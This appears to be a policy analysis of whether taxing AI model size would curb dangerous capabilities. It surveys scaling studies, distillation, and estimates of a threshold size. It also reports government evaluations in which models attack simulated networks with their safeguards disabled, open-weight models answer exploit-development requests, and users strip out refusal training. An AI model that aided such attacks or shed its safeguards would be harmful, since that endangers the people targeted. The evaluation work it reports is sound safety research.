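Distillation only partly weakens the case for the tax, because somebody has to train the large teacher model first. If the tax prevented that, there would be nothing to distil. But once a capable large model exists and outsiders can obtain its answers, the teacher's size doesn't limit how small the models trained on those answers can be.

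Tool access is the last substitute for size. Sugiura and colleagues repeated their exams with a terminal and web access, and told the models not to consult answer keys. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which has roughly half a trillion parameters, rose from 73.1% without tools to 91.5% with them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion, rose from 83.4% to 92.9%. The smaller model with tools therefore beat the larger one without them, and the gap between the two fell from about 10 points to less than 2 when both had tools. Most errors in the original test came from missing knowledge, and the models found much of it in the Japanese government's database of statutes.

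The three models that led without tools also led with them, and the overall ranking changed little (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means no change). Sugiura and colleagues think a model with prior knowledge of a subject is better at choosing what to look up. They also report each model's best result from two or three software set-ups, which somewhat inflates the scores with tools.

### A puzzle solver with 7 million parameters

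One recent network, the Tiny Recursive Model, seems to break the link between size and ability. It has 7 million parameters, and GPT-3 Small has 18 times as many. Its creator, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Less is More*, published in 2025, she reports that the network solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version and 8% in the harder second version. In the same comparison, DeepSeek-R1, with 96,000 times as many parameters, solved 15.8% of the first set, and the best large general model, xAI's Grok 4, solved 66.7%.

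The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to revise the draft. The same two layers do all of this, so the network is an extreme case of the parameter reuse described above.

The result disproves the idea that hard reasoning puzzles always require billions of parameters, but it is weak evidence of general ability, because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network only on puzzles of this kind. She multiplied them into many variants by recolouring and rotating the grids. The training material included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test puzzles' solutions. The network can't read a sentence or write a line of code, and she had to train separate networks for Sudoku and for mazes. DeepSeek-R1, which was tested on the same puzzles, is a single network that can also write software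 and translate.

Chess computers have long excelled at one task without being generally capable. IBM's Deep Blue, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues use as an example of heavy inference compute, examined over 100 million positions a second but could only play chess. Such narrow systems matter for the tax only if some dangerous capability is narrow enough for them to learn.

### Training compute and exam scores in 809 models

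The largest study of scale and capability looks at training compute instead of size. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and calculated its compute from its size and training tokens. Then they fitted

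logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), the logarithm of the odds. The period effect measures improvements in method that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect measures one company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is what is specific to a single model. With this coefficient, ten times more compute multiplies the odds by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%.

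Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. In the full sample, 47% of the variation is specific to individual models. This is partly because a little further training for a special purpose can change a published model's score considerably, while its size stays the same and its compute hardly changes. About 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data are versions of only 211 base models.

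But efficiency also varies widely among the major developers' own models. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On the fitted curve, 41 times as much compute raises a score from 30% to 60%, so two models trained by the same company in the same period with the same compute can differ by that much.

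Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They calculated this figure differently, by taking the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and working out how much of each one's score the fitted equation assigns to compute. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. Between the two models, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute rose about 5,000-fold. The growth in compute alone would account for more than the whole improvement.

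That is good evidence that scale produced the record scores, but not that compute reliably ranks the leading models of a single period. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, the coefficient on compute was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. A tenfold increase in compute therefore made less difference among the large models than among the small ones.

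The GPT-4.5 figure is also uncertain, because OpenAI has published neither the model's size nor its training data. Mertens and colleagues use outside estimates that imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly nine times Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3. They repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the best model of the last period. Compute then accounts for most of the rise in the logit, 1.5 out of about 1.8, but no longer all of it. This split is approximate because the components in their table don't add up to the stated total.

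None of this measures parameters directly. If developers had increased model size and training text by the same factor, a 5,000-fold rise in compute would mean only a 71-fold rise in size. The sample also ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on inference compute.

Distillation distorts the figures for small models as well. Over the period, the least training compute a major developer's model needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, to about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. NVIDIA made Minitron by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. The original had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. With that run included, Minitron needed more compute than the previous record holder.

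### Testing parameter count directly

Studies that compare scores with parameter counts are smaller and give mixed results. Li's test of obscure facts, described above, is the largest. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also measured factual recall and found that Llama models did consistently better for their size than Gemma and Qwen models. Sugiura and colleagues plotted models' scores on exams taken without tools against their total parameters. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), people graded models' answers to 236 questions about literature and linguistics. The table adds the study of false beliefs and includes only open-weight models, whose sizes are public.

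| Test | Number of models | Variation that size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 93 | 91% |
| Factual recall | 28 | 71% |
| Japanese finance exams | 9 | 67% |
| False-belief stories | 41 | 44% (with training tokens and instruction tuning included) |
| Literary and linguistic analysis | 14 | no significant correlation |

Size predicts scores best on tests of memory, which fits the limit on stored facts described above. The last row leaves open whether size matters for literary analysis, because a correlation across only 14 models must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant. *The LALA Benchmark* found a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models, but that figure depends on assumed sizes for three proprietary models.

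The exam result is the most current of these, but it is easy to overrate. With nine models, a correlation of 0.82 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.96. The two highest scores also come from the same 2.8-trillion-parameter network, before (Kimi K3) and after (Kimi K3.1 Pro) further training that added 3.5 points without adding parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest among the other seven models, beating three models about twice its size by 11 to 15 points.

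The figure for obscure facts is high partly because the largest model in Li's sample is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. Over such a range, even a loose relationship explains most of the variation. A tax has to distinguish between models that are much closer in size. If Li's errors follow a normal distribution, a model ten times the size of another will recall more facts in about 99% of cases, but a model twice the size will do so in only about 76%. The larger model presumably wins less often on tests that depend less on memory.

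It is also unclear which ranking a model's size should predict, because models rank differently on different tests. According to its developer, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. On the Japanese exams, it trails GPT-6 Astra by 10 points.

### The average model and the best small one

The evidence partly supports the premise that larger models are more capable in general. The record scores came with enormous increases in scale, so a fee on the largest training runs would mostly have fallen on the most capable models. Below the frontier, size is a poor guide to which of two models is better, unless one is many times larger or the task depends mainly on memory.

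The premise also requires more than a correlation, because a trend line gives the size at which a typical model reaches some level of ability, while N* depends on the smallest model that does. The figures from Mertens and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the difference. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency is symmetric, a model at the 90th percentile needs 6.4 times less compute than the median model to reach the same ability. If its developer cuts parameters and training text by the same factor, it needs 2.5 times fewer parameters. On these assumptions, a regulator who read N* off the trend line would set it at least 2.5 times too high, even if methods never improved.

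## Which dangerous abilities depend on size

Exam scores are a poor guide to danger. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 92.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that the two were within a point of each other on a mathematics competition. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The exam scores are close partly because both models are near full marks, but anyone who relied on them would still have judged the two about equally dangerous.

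### From size to harm

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a chain that runs from training compute to capability to risk, by which they mean the likelihood and severity of harm. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a "very imperfect" one, because compute is a step further away. Parameter count is further away still, since it is only one of the two quantities that make up compute. Other things come in at every link:

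- Between size and compute: the amount of training text, and the share of the parameters that each token uses.
- Between compute and capability: the quality of the data, tools, inference compute and post-training, which is whatever training the developer adds after the main run.
- Between capability and risk: safeguards, access to the model, the number and skill of the people who want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared.

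Post-training can be elaborate, though it adds no parameters. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained specialist models in different fields and then distilled them into one.

A model's danger also depends on its safeguards and on who controls access to it. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and ban some of them. Once the weights are public, nobody can do that, and users can also undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI saw no refusals in its own cyber and biology tests. A closed model of the same size could be much less dangerous but would owe the same tax.

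Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and not to decide whether a company may go ahead with something risky. A prohibitive tax on size would base that decision on parameter count, which is a cruder measure than compute.

### Cyber attack

Open-weight models provide the best evidence on cyberattacks, because their sizes are public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require ten years' experience in security. It also has them attack simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

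In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 4 to 7 months behind frontier closed models. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

These lags can't be converted into parameters, because Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Comparing the open-weight models with each other is more informative. The table adds Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The British and American institutes tested it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The sizes come from NVIDIA (2026) for GLM-5.2, from DeepSeek for its own model, and from Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security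 Benchmarks* for Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai hasn't stated an active parameter count for GLM-5.2, so the table gives the count for GLM-5, an earlier model with the same basic design.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Average progress in The Last Ones (32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | step 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | less than GLM-5.2 |
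| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | step 17 |
| Leading US models | undisclosed | undisclosed | step 28.5 |

The Decoder reported that V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model when it came out. GLM-5.2 beat it with less than half the parameters, and may have needed less compute as well. By the usual formula, training took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro and about 6.8 × 10²⁴ for GLM-5, though Z.ai hasn't said how much further training went into GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is also about two months newer than V4-Pro, so better methods may explain part of its lead.

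Kimi K3 is better evidence that size matters, as it is the largest and most capable of the three. It completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. But on ExploitBench it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. So 2.8 trillion parameters were not enough, at least with Moonshot's training. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain the shortfall. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a student model learns little about attacks from a teacher model that refuses to demonstrate them.

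Cyber ability doesn't rise in step with general ability either. CAISI puts GLM-5.2 level with a model from December 2025 in general ability and with one from February 2026 in cyber, so its cyber ability is ahead of its general ability. Epoch AI's indexes show the reverse for leading open-weight models. Since January 2026 these have trailed by four months on average in general capability, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a cyber gap of six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3.

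AISI treats its results on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks. The networks have no active defenders, and a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

### Can a model be too large for security work?

A preprint from November 2026 claims that beyond a certain size, extra parameters make a model worse at security. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, start from the fact that an attack often appears as an oddity in otherwise normal data, such as a strange value in a web request. A small model knows too little about normal data to recognise it. A large model, they argue, knows normal data so well that it corrects the oddity, much as a fluent reader overlooks a misprint. They write the security information a model can use as

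U(N) = K(N) × R(N)

where K is the model's knowledge of normal data, which rises with size, and R is the share of the attack signal that survives inside the network, which falls. The product is then largest at some intermediate size.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two is an unproved assumption. Their derivation of the peak is also faulty, because it multiplies a lower bound on K by an upper bound on R, which gives no bound on the product. Their proof that R falls assumes that the network works only from the corrected input, so it already assumes part of the loss of information.

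Their experiments don't make up for this. In one family of models trained on the same text, the internal representations of normal and malicious requests were closer together in the larger models. But the comparison uses layers 8 and 12 in every model, and those layers come earlier in the processing in a deeper network. Representations can also be close together and still easy to tell apart. The peak comes from twelve models on one benchmark of 1,000 records. One of the twelve, which had special security training, did better than larger models and needed a separate curve.

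The benchmark also tests whether models can detect attacks, and a model writing an exploit has nothing odd to overlook. The claim therefore gives no reason to think that very large models are bad at attacking. If true, it would slightly favour the tax, because defenders could manage with smaller models.

### Persuasion

Researchers have studied the effect of scale most thoroughly for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

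Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). For models trained on the same amount of text, a tenfold increase in compute is a tenfold increase in size. Among open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, the gain was 1.83 points. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, it was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it could easily be zero.

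Post-training made a bigger difference than scale. OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025 shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the version from August 2024 by 8.6, although the two are thought to be equal in scale. In a direct comparison the difference was 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer GPT-4o also shifted opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, both probably much larger. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

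Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make small models more persuasive. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Based on the trend among identically post-trained models, the same gain from size alone would take about fifty times as many parameters.

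That comparison overstates what the small model can do alone, because the second model, which acted as the judge, was a version of GPT-4o. The complete system was therefore large, even though the model that held the conversation was small. A propagandist would need a judge of similar quality, and the result doesn't show how small that judge could be. But since a little post-training can affect persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in scale, size is a poor predictor of how persuasive a commercial model will be.

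### Biology

In biology, two different kinds of model could be dangerous. General language models can explain methods and help someone who is stuck. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Specialised biological models are trained on molecular data, such as protein sequences, and predict how molecules are built or how they behave. Many are far smaller than the leading language models because they don't need to cover subjects such as law or literature.

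Size may well predict how much a language model can help a person with little training, because much of that help is recalled knowledge. But size is nearly useless for comparing a language model with a specialised one. A specialised model is mainly useful to people who already understand its output. A tax on size would exempt such a model, even though it could matter more when used by those people than a language model a thousand times its size.

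A language model could also operate a specialised model as a tool, which would let people with less training use the specialised model's output. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that focusing narrowly on advanced capabilities neglects the harm that present models could do when combined with smaller specialised tools.

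Language models differ in this field partly because their safeguards differ. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measured how readily the models answered rather than their ability.

### Automated AI research

A system that automates AI research would propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results. This danger differs from the others because the system could discover how to build other dangerous models with fewer parameters.

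There is little evidence on size because the companies with the leading systems keep their parameter counts secret. Some results are available for programming, which makes up a large part of the work. AISI reports that success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. On a harder CAISI test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41.7% and 43.8%. That difference is well within the margin of error, although V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these two are much larger than the open-weight models or were trained better for this kind of work.

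Programming is also only part of research. A laboratory needs chips to run its experiments, and a tax on model size would not limit how many chips it has.

### Skill, stored knowledge and looking things up

Better methods let developers fit a skill into fewer parameters, but in Li's test they brought little or no such gain for recall of obscure facts. If a danger depends mainly on stored facts, the model size it requires should change less over time, and a tax on size should work better against it.

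AI research and much of cyber attack depend mostly on skill. Irregular found Kimi K3 especially good at adapting public exploit techniques to unfamiliar conditions and at building its own tools. The help a language model can give a novice in biology depends more on knowledge.

Persuasion may not require much stored knowledge, because a model doesn't need parameters to store facts it invents. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

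Even where knowledge is essential, storing it may not take many parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a fairly small model can store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia, and the facts needed for any one kind of attack are presumably a small fraction of that. General models need far more parameters to recall an obscure fact because they train on everything at once, and that fact has to share the model's parameters with all the others. A developer who cared about a single field could leave most facts from other fields out of the training data.

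The argument for size is weaker still when a model can look facts up. On the Japanese exams, web access and other tools more than made up for a fivefold difference in size. A model can also work from documents its user supplies. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but both can take in a million tokens at a time, which is around 4 megabytes of text, or several long books.

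Documents can't fully replace what a model knows. Some practical knowledge exists only in the heads of people who have done the work, and a model must know enough about a subject to recognise which document it needs. These limits give a large model an advantage, especially when its user is a novice who can't help with the search, but they don't establish that dangerous knowledge requires a certain number of parameters.

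### The developers with the most compute

Supporters of the tax can still point out that the most dangerous general systems so far have come from the developers with the most compute. In AISI's cyber tests, the most capable models have always been closed. Much of the improvement in record exam scores also came from compute. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 did so well for its size, had already doubled its models from 355 to 744 billion parameters. In *GLM-5*, it called scaling one of the most important ways to improve them.

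The newest evidence fits the pattern. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted route to compromise. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better start than intended. But models had not done this kind of independent research on any earlier AISI network, testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools.

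None of this evidence isolates the effect of size, because the companies with the most compute can also spend the most on post-training, data and staff. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into the network, against 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and cost about 60% less to run. Without the parameter counts, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model is larger, smaller or the same size.

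For a policy of delay, though, it may be enough that the largest developers are the first to develop dangerous abilities. A tax that slowed them would postpone the first appearance of such an ability, whatever mix of size and training produced it. It might also slow other developers, to the extent that they learn from the leaders' outputs.

The tax would then also have to cover the models that follow the leading ones, which can be much smaller. A tax starting at one trillion parameters would have exempted GLM-5.2, even though AISI found it about as good at short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier.

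## How large a dangerous model would have to be

To set a threshold that catches models like GLM-5.2, a legislator would need to estimate N*, the required size. A single number isn't enough, because N* depends on several other things.

- **The capability.** Drafting a persuasive message and breaking into a defended network need different models, and succeeding once in ten attempts takes less than succeeding every time.
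- **The date.** Better methods fit the same ability into fewer parameters, so an estimate made with the methods of 2020 may be far too high for 2026.
- **The inference budget.** For the price of one attempt by Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, an attacker could give a standard model with one billion parameters 104 attempts.

N* is the smallest total parameter count at which a developer, using the methods of a given date, could build a model that performs a given dangerous task at a given success rate and inference cost. Most published estimates leave out at least one of these conditions, which makes them hard to check.

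### Comparison with the brain

The human brain can do everything AGI would have to do, so many forecasters start with the brain. A parameter sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, which is roughly what a synapse, the junction between two neurons, does in the brain. That makes the brain's 100 billion neurons, which Sammet and Wale compared models with, the wrong unit. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so at one parameter per synapse, a model would need 100 to 1,000 trillion parameters. Nobody knows, however, whether one parameter does as much as one synapse.

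Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts operations instead. Each synapse passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, and he allows roughly 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying these by the number of synapses gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹. Tim Dettmers considers even 10²¹ too low, though *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* disputes his argument. Too little is known about the brain to settle this yet. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

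Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned Carlsmith's figure into a parameter count. Her subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She calculates as follows:

1. She takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplies it by ten, because she expects the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain. That gives 10¹⁶.
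2. In typical networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs.
3. To keep pace with human speech and reactions, the network would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second.
4. Each parameter therefore accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. Dividing 10¹⁶ by these figures gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters.

Cotra's central estimate is 3 × 10¹⁴ (300 trillion) parameters, about a hundred times the size of Kimi K3. Steps 2 and 3 are the weakest because they describe how engineers happened to build networks in 2020. Cotra points out that a designer could in theory combine very heavy computation with very few parameters.

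Cotra also considers a much smaller figure. The human genome fits into about 750 megabytes, and it contains the instructions for growing a brain that can learn everything else. If a model needed one parameter per byte, 750 million would be enough. She doubts this, because each parameter would have to do millions of operations per step, and she thinks researchers would already have adopted such a design if it were easy, since it would save so much training compute. The mouse genome is also about as long as the human one, so by the same logic a network on the scale of a mouse brain should have cost only about $2.25 million to train. Researchers had tried to build models that learn a new game within minutes, but by 2020 they had not succeeded.

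Cotra's report has six biological anchors, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. Two of them, one based on a human lifetime and the other on the whole of evolution, specify training compute but not model size.

### How the brain estimates have held up

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, thought GPT-4 supported the comparison with the brain. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 used 560 trillion operations per token. At about seven tokens a second, which Aguirre took as the speed of human thought, that is several times 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to Carlsmith's central figure.

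The leaked number can't be right. At two operations per parameter, it would require 280 trillion active parameters, but outside estimates put GPT-4's total at about 1.8 trillion. The intended figure was probably 560 *billion* operations. Even if GPT-4 used every parameter on every token, it would need only about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Aguirre considers GPT-4 about as good as a typical person at many text tasks. If so, it uses far less computation than the central estimate for the brain, which suggests that brain comparisons overstate what a model needs, at least for work with text.

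Carlsmith warned against reading his figures as minimums. The brain shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for a task, but a machine may need less computation to do the same task.

Cotra has revised her forecasts several times, mostly by changing the dates. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One of her reasons was that she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, which also lowers N*. Another was that developers might get by with training on short tasks, which would save training compute but not necessarily parameters. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

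A commenter on the *Two-year update* used the Chinchilla result to question the size estimate. A brain can't easily take in more data, because that would require a longer life or faster neurons. It may therefore be larger than it would need to be if it had unlimited data, and a much smaller network trained on far more text might match it. Another commenter replied that the larger network would still learn faster from anything new, which matters if the dangerous ability is coping with unfamiliar situations.

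*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the error in Cotra's original dates to her assumption that algorithms would improve more slowly than they did. Her estimate of 300 trillion parameters is for the network designs of 2020, so faster progress makes it less useful for any later year.

### A small reasoning core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks most of a large model's parameters do nothing for its intelligence. He expects developers to separate a "cognitive core" from the rest. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing this core as a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopaedic knowledge for capability. *Karpathy in 2026*, a summary of his views, gives a figure of roughly one billion parameters for a core trained on high-quality data and connected to an external memory.

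Karpathy argues that models use parameters on memorising obscure passages because developers train them to predict text from all over the internet. In remarks from 2024 that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, he says that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in this material. He thinks models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because he expects large models to help rewrite the material into a purer form on which developers can then train small ones.

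Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that a model's ability to reason can be separated so cleanly from its knowledge. A model learns a technique from examples, and removing its knowledge of the examples might remove the technique as well. He also cites research by Anthropic on the concepts that models form. A question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, but in a large one it also activates broader patterns such as "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning depends on broad concepts that don't fit into a small network, a strong reasoning core of that size may be impossible.

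The DeepSeek-R1 experiment partly supports Karpathy's estimate of a one-billion-parameter core, because a 32-billion-parameter student model kept most of its teacher's skill at competition mathematics. But that student is still 32 times the size of Karpathy's core, and mathematics requires unusually little factual knowledge. His estimate is also a forecast about future methods, and in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he put AGI about a decade away.

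A tax might slow this route, because the large models that prepare the training material must exist first. But some already exist, and several of those are open-weight.

### What existing models prove

Existing models give firmer numbers, but only upper bounds. If a model with N parameters shows a dangerous ability, then N* for that ability is at most N. A model of the same size that lacks the ability does almost nothing to show that N* is larger than N, because a better-trained one might have it.

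Two of the largest open-weight models of 2026 give upper bounds on N*. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so N* for roughly that success rate was at most the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, given the methods of mid-2026 and the test's inference budget. For GLM-5.2's level of skill on AISI's short cyber tasks, N* was at most that model's 753 billion parameters. Both bounds could be much too high, since neither company was trying to find the smallest network capable of these results.

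Kimi K3 also never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. The leading American models did, and they may be smaller than Kimi K3, so its failure doesn't show that this ability takes more than 2.8 trillion parameters. Li estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence checked Li's method and, after making their own corrections, got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They warned that these numbers are better evidence of the method's weakness than of the models' true sizes.

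Failed tests are weak evidence even about the model that failed. A model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). Its users may also improve its performance without adding parameters, by finding better prompts, adding tools or training it further.

To establish a true lower limit, someone would have to show that no method could do better. There are two partial ways of doing this:

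- The limit on stored facts sets a minimum size for recall, but not for a model that can look the facts up.
- The scaling law gives a minimum size for a given loss, but only for one way of building and training networks, and the two fits described earlier disagree almost fourfold about that minimum.

The harmlessness of small models is still fair evidence about N* today, though much weaker evidence about N* in five years. Companies earn money from small models that perform well, so if thousands of developers fail to give small models an ability, methods known today probably can't do it. Cotra uses the same reasoning against her genome anchor.

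Each new model can therefore only lower the best proven figure for N* or leave it unchanged, so a regulator who relies on proven cases will always use a number that is too high or, at best, exactly right.

### The estimates compared

| Basis | What the model could do | Parameters | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the genome (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 0.75 billion | Nobody knows how to build such a network |
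| Cognitive core (Karpathy) | General reasoning, with facts looked up | about 1 billion | Reasoning may depend on stored knowledge |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks, level with Claude Opus 4.6 | at most 753 billion | Gives only an upper limit |
| Kimi K3 | A 32-step network attack, once in ten attempts | at most 2.8 trillion | Gives only an upper limit |
| Synapse count | Everything a human brain does | 100–1,000 trillion | Assumes one parameter per synapse |
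| Brain computation (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 300 trillion (range 10–100,000 trillion) | Assumes the network designs of 2020 |

The genome figure and Cotra's central estimate differ by a factor of 400,000, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. If the top of her range is included, the spread is about eight orders of magnitude.

The estimates differ partly because the rows refer to different abilities and different dates. For cyber attack, N* can't be above 2.8 trillion, because an open-weight model with that many parameters has already done it, so the brain estimates are irrelevant. But if Karpathy's billion is a realistic lower end, the remaining range still covers almost three and a half orders of magnitude. For transformative AI, no existing model sets an upper limit, so the full range of estimates remains.

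### Whether there is a single dangerous size

A threshold makes most sense if danger appears suddenly at some size. Some research on language models seemed to show abilities appearing this way. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do some of it.

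If dangerous abilities emerge like this, testing a series of harmless models gives no warning about the next one. But the same research also poses a problem for a tax on size, because abilities that appeared suddenly in one family of models appeared at a different size in another. In Google's LaMDA family, arithmetic appeared only at 68 billion parameters, about five times the size at which it appeared in GPT-3. On 14 other tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

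*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are correct. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 59%. The underlying skill may have improved steadily with size while the score jumped. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic largely turned into smooth curves.

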